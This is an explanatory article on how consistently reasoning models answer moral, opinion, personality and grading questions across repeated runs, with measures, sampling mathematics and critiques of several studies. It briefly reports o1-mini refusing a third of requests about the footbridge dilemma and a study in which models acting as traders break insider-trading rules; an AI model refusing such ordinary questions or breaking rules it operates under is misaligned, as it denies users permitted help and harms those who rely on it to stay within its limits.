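# Run-to-run stability of reasoning models on moral, evaluative and unverifiable questions

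## What run-to-run stability means and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It chooses each word partly at random, so two people who send it the same question can receive different reasoning and sometimes opposite conclusions. A run is one independent answer in a fresh conversation, and run-to-run stability is how often, or how closely, the verdicts from repeated runs on an identical prompt agree. For arithmetic or code, an answer key or a test can show which of two conflicting answers is right, but such checks rarely exist for moral dilemmas, essay grades and matters of opinion.

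The footbridge dilemma shows how much replies to the same prompt can vary. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent one prompt about the dilemma to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, in 1,000 separate requests, asking for a yes or no on pushing the man. The model answered yes in 40.1% of the requests and no in 19.4%, evaded the question in 7.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed the refusals mainly to content restrictions. Among the clear answers, yes was about twice as common as no.

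Those four shares estimate the model's verdict distribution, which is the probability that it gives each possible verdict on one prompt. A user who asks once sees a single draw from that distribution. On the better-known version of the problem, where pulling a lever sends the trolley towards one person instead of five, the same model answered yes in 99.2% of 1,000 requests. Stability therefore depends on both the model and the question, and a model that is stable on average across many questions can still split almost evenly between verdicts on a few of them.

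### From prompt to verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, a sampler draws one, and the drawn token joins the text that the next step builds on. A reasoning model goes through this loop for the whole chain before it starts on the answer. With x for the prompt, c for a chain and v for a verdict:

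$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, c)$$

The second factor can be near 0 or 1 for every chain even when the verdict distribution is wide. In that case, each chain almost completely determines its verdict, and the verdict varies between runs because the model samples different chains.

Temperature, written T, is the setting that controls how much luck the sampler allows. The model gives each token i a raw score z, and the sampler uses the probabilities

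$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, this share approaches 100%, and always picking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning, whose verdict may differ from the one most sampled chains would reach. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore make a model look steady without showing how its verdicts would divide under sampling.

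Raising the temperature does not always make a model's answers vary. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only", reports near-identical ratings over 20 samples per item at temperatures from 0 to 2, because the model had put almost all its probability on one response. The study concludes that runs of one model are noise around a single fixed judgment, unlike the answers of a sample of people. That description suits a model with such concentrated probability, but it suits o1-mini on the footbridge dilemma much less well, since no single judgment accounts for half its replies.

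The effect of temperature depends on what the researcher measures. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, moving eleven models from temperature 0 to their vendors' recommended settings made no statistically significant difference to their positions on either of its two axes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a single scenario in which a model acting as a trader can break insider-trading rules, and changing the temperature moved one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. A model's position on an axis averages its answers to many items, so it can stay the same even when individual answers change in opposite directions.

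Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, running three at temperature zero. The other two ran at their providers' defaults. Anthropic's interface does not allow zero with extended thinking, and OpenAI's default is above zero. Madur gives no reason for either rule. One possible reason is that always picking the most likely token can trap a long chain of thought in a loop, but this is a guess.

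### Why identical calls differ even at zero

Even greedy decoding does not remove chance altogether, because computers round numbers. A processor that stores numbers with limited precision rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The two sums differ in the last digit in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, but match in a 32-bit format. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads, and the order of addition depends on the type of processor, how many processors share the work and how many requests they handle together.

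An error of that size matters only where two tokens nearly tie. In one reported case, one machine configuration gave the next word a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have", while another gave 46.64% and 46.65%, so the two runs diverged from that word on.

Such a tie has many more chances to occur in a long chain, and Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens is often minimal in reasoning models. They ran four small models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, compared with 1.71 for a non-reasoning model of the same size. The reasoning model's variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

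Those figures compare different machines, but outputs can also vary when someone sends the same request twice to one commercial service. The server processes each request in a batch with whatever other requests arrive at that moment, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a primary reason why most services look nondeterministic to their users, and adds that purpose-built computing routines can make outputs identical to the last bit regardless of the batch.

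Measurements on whole systems show that setting the temperature to zero does not make results stable from run to run. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) reran reasoning systems on tasks with checkable answers at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. They suggest batching and other features of the providers' infrastructure as possible causes, but leave testing these to later work.

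The insider-trading study found something similar for a moral choice. Its rate of violations varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six repeats of 300 samples each, and lowering the temperature did not reduce the variation. However, a rate near 50% measured on 300 samples has a standard error of 2.9 points, so six such batches would typically span about 7 points by chance alone. The variation at ordinary temperatures is therefore roughly what sampling predicts, and only its persistence at low temperatures is evidence about how the models are served.

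### Questions without a key

An unverifiable question has no agreed answer or external check against which a reply can be marked. Verifiability comes in degrees. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and sorted them by how much scoring guidance the examiners publish. Some have criteria with several levels, some have a single criterion that an answer either meets or misses, and some have at most a reference answer. The boards release no official answer for eight of the 24; they withhold keys for essays and translations. Even essay grading can be checked in one case, since an empty answer sheet should earn nothing.

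Answers about everyday moral conflicts are harder to check. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum whose members tell each other who was in the wrong. The forum's verdict records what its members thought. They hold that correctness is undefined for such judgments, so a change in a model's verdict cannot count as an error around a true value. On a question of opinion, such as whether a government should raise a tax, two contrary answers may both be reasonable.

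This limits the usefulness of self-consistency, a popular remedy that samples several chains and keeps the most frequent final answer. On arithmetic, a researcher can check the winning answers against a key to see whether voting raised accuracy. Moral questions have no such key. Voting still makes the output more repeatable, but it does so equally when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. If a model answers "permissible" with probability 0.8, a majority of three runs is "permissible" with probability 0.90, and two such majorities agree 81% of the time, compared with 68% for two single runs.

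### Separating noise from other inconsistency

Early reports of inconsistent moral advice did not separate the possible causes. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In fresh conversations, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. But the prompts also differed in wording, so the contradictions may come from the phrasing, from chance or from both.

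To tell these apart, a researcher first needs a noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change between runs of the same prompt. A flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two stated conditions, means little unless it is compared with that floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each Reddit dispute three times, unaltered, on four non-reasoning models. The three verdicts did not all match in 3.9% of disputes for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, averaging 8.3% across the four models. Trivial edits to the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and they conclude that such edits fall largely within the noise. Retelling a dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

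The conclusion about trivial edits is less secure than it looks because the two percentages measure different things. The floor is the chance that three runs don't all agree, while the flip rate is the chance that one new run differs from the majority of the earlier three. For a verdict with two possible values, noise alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the floor, so the comparable floor is about 3% to 5.5%. Compared with that range, trivial edits may have had a small effect. The effect of point of view is far above both the original floor and this adjusted one.

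Repeating a prompt cannot reveal a bias that the prompt itself carries. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore posed each dilemma in matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as which answer comes first on the page, and used 1.35 million fresh calls to do it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when that course has the first place, and p₋ the probability when it has the second. Then

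$$b = p_+ - p_-, \qquad z = p_+ + p_- - 1$$

where b is the pull of position and z is the model's stance once that pull cancels out. Take a model that always picks whatever stands first. Every run on either form would agree with every other run on that form, and run-to-run stability would be perfect. Yet b would be 1 and z would be 0, which means that the model had shown no stance on the dilemma at all.

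Disagreement between models is different from instability between runs. In Madur's published footbridge example, Gemini 3 Flash called the push permissible and the other four models rejected it, but each model could still give the same answer on every run. In the Reddit study, each model gave the same answer in all three runs on at least 86.6% of disputes, while pairs of models agreed on between 63.4% and 77.3%.

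### The measures

For categorical verdicts, the simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the chance that two runs match. If the model gives verdict k with probability pₖ, that chance is Σpₖ². For o1-mini, it is 31% on the footbridge problem, with evasions and refusals counted as separate categories, and 98% on the lever problem. Unanimity over several runs is a stricter test. Its probability over r runs is Σpₖʳ, which falls as r grows unless the model always gives the same verdict. A report of "90% consistent" therefore needs to include the number of runs that had to match.

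Normalised entropy uses the whole distribution. It is

$$\text{normalised entropy} = \frac{\sum_k p_k \log(1/p_k)}{\log K}$$

where K is the number of possible verdicts. It equals 0 when one verdict always comes up and 1 when all of them are equally likely. Scherrer, Shi, Feder and Blei brought this approach to moral questions early on, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), where they inferred a model's moral beliefs from sampled answers and the entropy of those answers. As Pfeffer and colleagues summarise the work, most models followed common sense where a scenario was clear and expressed uncertainty elsewhere. van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed normalised entropy from 15 runs on each of 200 disputes, with five possible verdicts, and found means from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Values from studies with different answer formats do not compare directly. An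 80–20 split between two verdicts scores 0.72 when only those two are on offer and 0.31 when the form lists five.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement on the same item, and Dₑ is the rate expected if verdicts were shuffled at random among items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 10% of pairs of runs disagree and 80% of all verdicts are "permissible", shuffling would give 32% disagreement, so alpha would be about 0.69. The formula works for any set of raters, so a reader has to check who they are. Madur's alpha of 0.78 in direct mode (reasoning switched off or at its minimum) uses the five models as raters, so it measures agreement between models.

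Grades need measures that register how far apart two scores are. The within-judge standard deviation is the typical spread of the marks when one model judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, marks the same answer repeatedly. A value of 0.08 of full marks, which Lin recorded for one judge, amounts to two marks on a 25-mark question. The intraclass correlation sets such noise against the real differences among the answers. Lin uses the form known as ICC(2,1), which asks for the same score and not merely the same ranking:

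$$\text{ICC} = \frac{A - E}{A + (k-1)\,E + k\,(J - E)/n}$$

In the formula, n is the number of answers, k is the number of judges, and the other three letters are mean squares, which measure variation among answers (A), variation among judges (J) and the remaining variation (E). The coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences among the answers. To measure run-to-run stability, a researcher uses k runs of one judge instead of k judges. The coefficient also falls when the answers are similar in quality, so a low value can be mistaken for instability. Research on stated opinions also uses a survey reliability score.

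### How many runs are enough

Three runs per question is a common design, but it often misses instability. If a model answers "permissible" with probability 0.8, two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and three all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. A model that gives the opposite answer on one run in five will therefore look perfectly stable about half the time. The table extends the calculation to other two-way splits.

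| Probability of the commoner verdict | Two runs agree | Three runs unanimous | Ten runs unanimous | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 28% | 0.6% | 7 |
| 0.80 | 68% | 52% | 11% | 14 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 91% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

Madur chose three runs as the smallest number that allows a majority vote on each scenario, and judged it sufficient because verdicts varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios in any configuration. But that count itself comes from only three runs per scenario, and it fits two different patterns equally well. The model could give its usual verdict about 98% of the time on every scenario, or it could always give the same verdict on 85 scenarios and split 80–20 on the other 15. The difference matters to a user asking one of those 15 questions. Madur recommends a replication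 with ten or more runs and estimates it would cost roughly $100.

*ReasonBENCH* contains the most explicit argument for a larger number of runs. The suite covers ten reasoning strategies and twelve models on six tasks, with 30 runs of every configuration. Potatmitis and colleagues justify the 30 in two steps. They first calculate how much a benchmark score can vary between runs before a true difference of 5 percentage points between two systems becomes hard to detect. For a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the standard deviation between runs must stay below about 2.1 points. They do not state how many runs per system this assumes, though the figure matches a test with five. They then suppose that the real standard deviation is 4 points and calculate that nine runs would give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the 2.1-point limit. Thirty runs is more than three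 times that minimum, and it narrows the median 95% confidence interval to under 2 points, from about 5 points with three runs.

That reasoning applies to the average score on a whole benchmark, where flips on separate items partly cancel, but not to the verdict on a single dilemma. If a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and the opposite verdict 5% of the time, thirty runs would miss the minority verdict about one time in five. If the split is 80–20, the estimate of the 80% share from thirty runs has a standard error of 7 points. A study of single verdicts may therefore need more runs per question than a benchmark does.

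However, more runs do not make up for having few questions. Huang's 1.35 million calls give very precise estimates of the answer probabilities on each dilemma, but every contrast uses at most eighteen dilemmas. He therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas and holding the repeated calls fixed.

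## The view that reasoning makes stated opinions less stable

Two research groups each found that most of the models they tested gave more varied answers when they reasoned first. One group surveyed ten models on subjects such as abortion, immigration and free speech, and the other had models fill in personality questionnaires. Both groups suspect that the reasoning itself causes the variation, because a model can argue differently each time and reach a different opinion.

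### Opinions asked five times over

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) introduces a survey of 401 questions on 20 topics that divide large groups of people. Fourteen topics pair opposing positions, such as socialism and capitalism. The other six cover global conflicts and personal preferences, including careers, sports and famous people. Every question has five graded answers, typically from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and an option to refuse.

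Kour and colleagues put each question to every model five times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for the letter of an answer. The reasoning prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning before choosing. The self-reflection prompt showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer, then asked it to confirm or change the answer. They left temperature and other sampling settings at each model's default to match ordinary use.

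To score the results, they gave each answer a position a, from −1 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other in steps of 0.5. For a question with k usable answers, the reliability score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|a_i - a_j|}{2}$$

The sum covers every pair of runs. Suppose a model answers "agree" four times and "neutral" once. Five runs form ten pairs; six match and four differ by 0.5. Each of those four contributes 0.25 after dividing by 2, so the total is 1, the average over ten pairs is 0.1, and the score is 0.90. A reversal lowers the score more, so four answers of "strongly agree" and one of "strongly disagree" score 0.60.

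Refusals need separate treatment because declining to answer is different from being neutral. Kour and colleagues place a refusal half a unit off the scale, beside its midpoint, so that it is equally far from agreement and disagreement. Switching between "refuse" and "neutral" therefore counts the same as moving one step along the scale.

A model's overall reliability is its average over all the questions, so it may not show that the answers to a few of them are very unsteady. A model that strays by one step in one run out of five on every question scores 0.90, and so does a model that is perfectly steady on three quarters of the questions but jumps from one extreme to the other in one run out of five on the rest.

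| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
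| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Reliability fell in nine of the ten models when they reasoned. The average fell from 0.92 under the direct prompt to 0.90 with reasoning and 0.88 after self-reflection. The exception, DeepSeek 2.5, scored 0.01 higher with reasoning but dropped below its direct score after self-reflection. DeepSeek 3 lost 0.01 with reasoning and regained it after self-reflection.

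The scale understates these differences, because a model that picked among the five graded answers at random would still average 0.60. The distance between runs, which is 1 minus the score, shows the change more clearly. Between the direct and self-reflection prompts, it more than doubled for Qwen 2.5 72B, from 0.05 to 0.11, and rose from about 0.01 to 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B. The direction is also hard to dismiss as chance. If reasoning made no difference and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine of ten scores would fall only about 1% of the time. This assumes the models are independent, which is generous, since several come from the same developer and all of them answered the same questions.

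### What might explain the fall

Kour and colleagues first checked whether the instability had an artificial cause, but found no consistent rise in unusable answers or refusals. They then suggested two explanations, neither of which they tested. Reasoning may expose a model to conflicting considerations that unsettle its answer, or the reasoning chains may vary and lead to different answers.

The check on refusals may be incomplete, because a fall in refusals can also lower the reliability score. A model that refuses in all five runs scores a perfect 1 on that question, but once it begins to answer, its answers can differ. The two GPT models refused more than any others under the direct prompt and much less when they reasoned. With refusals counted as neutral, the average distance of GPT-4o's answers from neutral also rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Some of its lost reliability may come from taking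 positions that it had previously avoided. This explanation does not fit Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers moved closer to neutral, from 0.79 to 0.69, as its reliability fell.

The published examples of changed answers suggest that some questions were ambiguous for a machine. Asked how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data, Llama 3.3 70B first answered "extremely concerned", treating the question from a human point of view. On reflection it chose "not at all concerned", because an AI has no personal data. Its view of privacy need not have changed between the two answers. It interpreted the question as being about a human the first time and an AI the second, and a fresh chain of reasoning could lead to either interpretation. This kind of ambiguity doesn't explain other reversals. For example, DeepSeek 2.5 disagreed that businesses should aim mainly to maximise profits for shareholders,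 then strongly agreed after reflecting.

Nine of the ten models were more consistent in one respect after self-reflection than under the direct prompt. Kour and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the five runs, then measured how closely its answers to different questions on the same topic agreed. Part of the gain may come from the averaging itself, which tends to pull answers towards the middle when runs disagree and so makes them look alike. Even so, a model's general position on a topic can hold steady while its answers to single questions become less predictable.

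### How much weight the survey can bear

Many of the changes are between 0.01 and 0.03, and the published scores have no confidence intervals. As a rough estimate, if scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 401 questions has a standard error of about 0.007, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.011. On that assumption, DeepSeek's changes of 0.01 could easily be due to chance, while drops of 0.03 or more are unlikely to be.

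The direct scores are also close to the maximum. A model at 0.99 has almost no room to improve, so almost any prompt change that affects its reliability will lower its score. This weakens the evidence from Llama 3.3 70B in particular. It is a much weaker explanation for Granite 3 8B's drop from 0.89 to 0.86.

Llama 3.3 70B is also a special case because it generated the survey questions. The researchers checked them by hand, but no outside experts or human respondents tested them for balance or clarity. The model's near-perfect direct score may be partly due to the questions being in its own phrasing, though nobody has tested that.

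The survey's largest limitation is that it used prompted reasoning, which the researchers requested in the prompt from models that may not have been trained to reason at length. The sample chain in their prompt is two sentences long. It gives one argument for taxing the rich and one against, then settles on a moderate increase. Reasoning models can write far more, although the amount varies widely. In Madur's comparison of five models, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A few sentences may raise a doubt without resolving it. If so, longer reasoning could restore some of the lost stability, but the survey cannot show whether it does.

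### Personality questionnaires and trained reasoning

The second study does include models trained to reason. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 29 models two standard psychological questionnaires in a test they call PERSIST. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "Is talkative", and the Short Dark Triad has 27, such as "Most people can be manipulated". Each model rated how well each statement applied to it, from 1 to 5. Most models completed the set 250 times, and the two Claude models 70 times, with the statements in a new random order each time.

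Tosato and colleagues varied reasoning in three ways:

- They ran GPT-OSS, OpenAI's pair of open-weight reasoning models, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.
- They compared seven sizes of Qwen3 and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off.
- They compared DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1, which are separate models of the same size, so their differences in training may matter as well as the reasoning.

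The measure of instability is the standard deviation of a model's ratings of each statement across runs, averaged over the 71 statements. In GPT-OSS, this average rose with each increase in reasoning effort. It was also higher with reasoning than without in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude comparisons. All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05 between effort levels, p < 0.01 between reasoning on and off). The tests pool the models within a group, and the increase held in most cases but not in every model.

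The size of the increase is harder to state because Tosato and colleagues show it only in a chart and give p-values in the text. A p-value indicates how surprising a difference would be if reasoning had no effect, and with enough data even a tiny difference can produce a very low one. The main figure in their text for the amount of variation comes from a separate experiment on model size, where even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model would reach 0.3 by rating a statement 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other, which is a noticeable variation on a five-point scale but far too small to count as a change of personality.

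Tosato and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when the model gave its chosen rating a high probability. In GPT-OSS and Qwen3, perplexity generally fell with reasoning while the spread of ratings grew. They describe the models as becoming more confident about individual responses and less consistent overall. Both findings can hold if each chain of reasoning nearly determines its own rating but different chains lead to different ratings. High confidence at the end of a chain is therefore a poor guide to whether a second run would give the same rating.

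### Question order and repetition

PERSIST does not measure run-to-run stability in the strict sense, because its runs are not identical. The models answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation that kept the earlier questions and answers, so shuffling the questions changed what a model had read before each one. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling adds variability only when the model keeps this history.

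The variance of a rating s then has two parts. With o for the order of the questions:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = E_o\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid o)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_o\big(E[s \mid o]\big)$$

The first term is the variation between repeated runs with the same question order (the noise floor), and the second is the variation from changing the order. In the experiment on model size, Tosato and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the first term, so question order accounts for nearly all the variation. In the reasoning experiment, they used a temperature of 0.6 both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Both terms contribute here, and the published results give only their total, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra variation comes from repetition.

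Reasoning could widen the gap by making a model more sensitive to what came earlier in the conversation. For example, a model that has just rated itself as reliable might refer to that rating when it reasons about whether it is careless. Shuffling alone cannot explain the gap, because the questions were shuffled both with and without reasoning. Tosato and colleagues instead argue that models produce different justifications across runs and so reach different conclusions on identical questions. That explanation is about repetition, but their design changed the question order on every run, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of order. They could have separated the two with the same number of runs by using 50 orders five times each instead of 250 orders once.

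The prompt may also have shortened the models' reasoning. It asked for a single digit, told the model to guess if unsure, and added "Don't overthink it". If the models reasoned less as a result, PERSIST has some of the same weakness as the opinion survey.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares answers to statements that describe a trait with answers to statements that describe its opposite. It finds that variation between people mostly reflects the traits, while variation between models mainly reflects a general tendency to answer in one direction. The finding is about differences between models, but the same tendency could vary between runs. If it does, PERSIST may have recorded changes in how readily a model agrees with statements of any kind.

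### Other tasks and newer models

Reasoning has also reduced agreement between runs on questions with checkable answers. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, asked two models yes-or-no questions about radiology images three times each. Switching on thinking mode lowered the share of questions that got the same answer all three times by 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.84 for Seed1.5-VL. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in both models.

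More recent work on open models also suggests that reasoning can make answers less stable, though it does not establish a general rule. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tested geographic questions with ten random seeds and found that thinking did not make the output more consistent. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B rejected a trap in the Hanoi material in two runs and was completely misled by it in another.

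The clearest evidence against the view comes from choices about risk, which also have no answer key. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before choosing between options. Reasoning generally raised an estimated parameter that increases as choices become more deterministic, so the models became more predictable, but not necessarily for good reasons. The estimated effect of an option's position on the page also grew in three of the four models, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed direction in the fourth. Kour and colleagues also used prompted reasoning, so the difference between prompted and trained reasoning cannot by itself explain the opposite results. The difference in tasks may matter more, since choosing between two gambles is a narrower task than rating a statement about abortion.

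Reasoning can change a model's opinion without making that opinion vary more from run to run. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning moved the value profiles of four models in a consistent direction, towards self-enhancement and conservation (a preference for order and tradition). Counting such a shift as instability would overstate how much reasoning destabilises opinions, because the model could still give the new opinion in every run. The opinion survey avoids this mistake because it compares runs only within the same prompt.

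Two studies from 2026 come close to repeating these tests on newer models. Madur's comparison of thinking and direct modes covers moral verdicts but not opinions or personality. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers six models answering questionnaires as simulated people, but its fidelity score measures resemblance to human respondents, not agreement between runs. High reasoning effort improved that score for three models and lowered it for the other three. When a panel of 30 simulated respondents was rerun on the same model, average answers moved by only 0.05 points on the rating scale, though individual answers may have changed more.

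As of October 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv have turned up no direct replication of the opinion survey or PERSIST on models released in 2026 with their own thinking modes. Replicating the opinion survey by asking all 401 questions five times in each of two modes would take only 4,010 calls per model. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would remove the effect of question order.

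## The view that reasoning makes grading more repeatable

Model judges that reason for longer tend to give more consistent marks when they regrade the same answer, the opposite of what happened with opinions and personality questionnaires. Lin provides the most direct evidence because the same judges regraded the same exam answers at several levels of reasoning effort. Other studies of model judges mostly agree, but many compare different models or change the prompt between runs, so it is harder to tell whether reasoning caused the difference.

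### Reasoning effort and repeated marks

Lin tested how much ability a judge needs when it has a good marking scheme. GPT-5.6 Sol, a top-tier OpenAI model, first read the published exam papers and extracted each question with its rubric. Lin uses "rubric" for the official answer plus any published criteria and the levels at which an answer can meet each one. The grading was then done by six judges, which were two cheaper models each run at low, medium and high effort. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in the same family as Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-sized model.

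The 24 questions are worth between 1 and 25 marks each and cover eight subjects, including physics, geography and Chinese. The same six configurations also answered them. Lin added two more answer sheets to these six, one with the official answers, which should earn nearly full marks, and one left empty. Each judge graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

| Judge | Within-judge standard deviation, low effort | Within-judge standard deviation, high effort | Change in average mark |
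|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.080 | 0.038 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.038 | 0.026 | +0.004 |

All the figures are shares of full marks. On a 25-mark question, Luna's typical variation fell from two marks to just under one.

Averaging several grades, the usual way to get a steadier mark, gives a sense of how large this effect is. The average of n independent grades has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single grade. One high-effort grade from Luna is therefore about as steady as the average of four or five of its low-effort grades, and one from Sonnet 5 is about as steady as the average of two of its own. The choice of model mattered as much as the effort setting, since Sonnet 5 at low effort was as steady as Luna at high effort.

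With more reasoning, each judge's marks varied less, but neither judge became noticeably stricter or more lenient. The judges still told good answers from bad ones. They gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers an average of 0.990. Their scores for Luna's own answers rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks when Luna used more effort to write them.

Across all six judges, 73% of repeated grades matched exactly, and the pooled within-judge standard deviation was 0.050. Repeats that differed typically did so by a large amount, about 0.14 of full marks. Three of the 288 gradings of the official answers fell below 0.9, and in each case the judge gave zero on one run and full marks on the other two.

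Variation fell in both models, but this result has not been tested much. Lin gives no confidence intervals for the within-judge standard deviations, which come from only 24 questions. The strongest judges in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded each sheet once at each effort level, so their results cannot show whether they also grade more consistently with more effort.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives some independent support to the finding that effort barely changes the marks themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 pairings of a text with a criterion, then repeated the judgments at high effort. The individual numbers changed, but the paper's main conclusions about accuracy, cost and agreement between judges did not.

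### What the official answer contributes

Lin next removed parts of the rubric to find out which part the judges relied on. These ablations used the twelve questions whose criteria have several levels or parts. In the first ablation, the judges saw the official answer but not the criteria. In the second, they saw only the question and the answer to be graded.

| What the judge had | Agreement between judges (ICC) | Change in average mark | Spread between answers |
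|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

The last column shows how far apart the judges scored the different writers' answers, relative to the full rubric. It is the median over the five questions where the answers clearly differed in quality.

Removing the criteria did not measurably change agreement. When the official answer was also removed, the judges gave higher marks and agreed less with one another. Reasoning effort also mattered again, as Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, a gap about twice as large as when the judges had the official answer.

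Lin's explanation is that a judge with the official answer only has to compare, while a judge without it has to work out the answer first. Results on individual questions support this. Without the official answer, the marks kept their full spread on two questions that a judge could solve for itself, one in mathematics and one in civics, but kept 30% to 36% of their spread on questions that a judge could only check against the official answer.

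However, the ablations do not measure how repeatable grading is without an official answer, because each judge graded each answer only once per condition. The coefficient of 0.628 measures agreement between six judges. Each judge might still have given the same mark every time, or might have become more erratic, which would also lower agreement between judges. Two more passes without the official answer would distinguish these explanations and would require 1,152 more grades, a third as many as the main experiment.

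The ablations also provide less evidence about essays than the number of questions suggests. Three of the twelve questions are essays for which the examiners publish no official answer. Once the criteria were removed, the judges of these essays had only the question and the essay, so the second ablation removed nothing more. The fall in agreement must therefore come from the other nine questions.

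The main experiment is similarly limited as evidence about unverifiable questions. Sixteen of its 24 questions have an official answer, and Lin reports the effect of effort on repeatability only for the whole set. Effort may improve repeatability more on the other eight, because the judge has more to work out, or less, because its reasoning can lead to different standards on different runs.

### Steady marks that do not separate answers

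Marks in Lin's study were most repeatable on the six questions with the least guidance. These questions have no published criteria, and five of them also have no official answer. The within-judge standard deviation on the six was 0.019, the lowest of any group.

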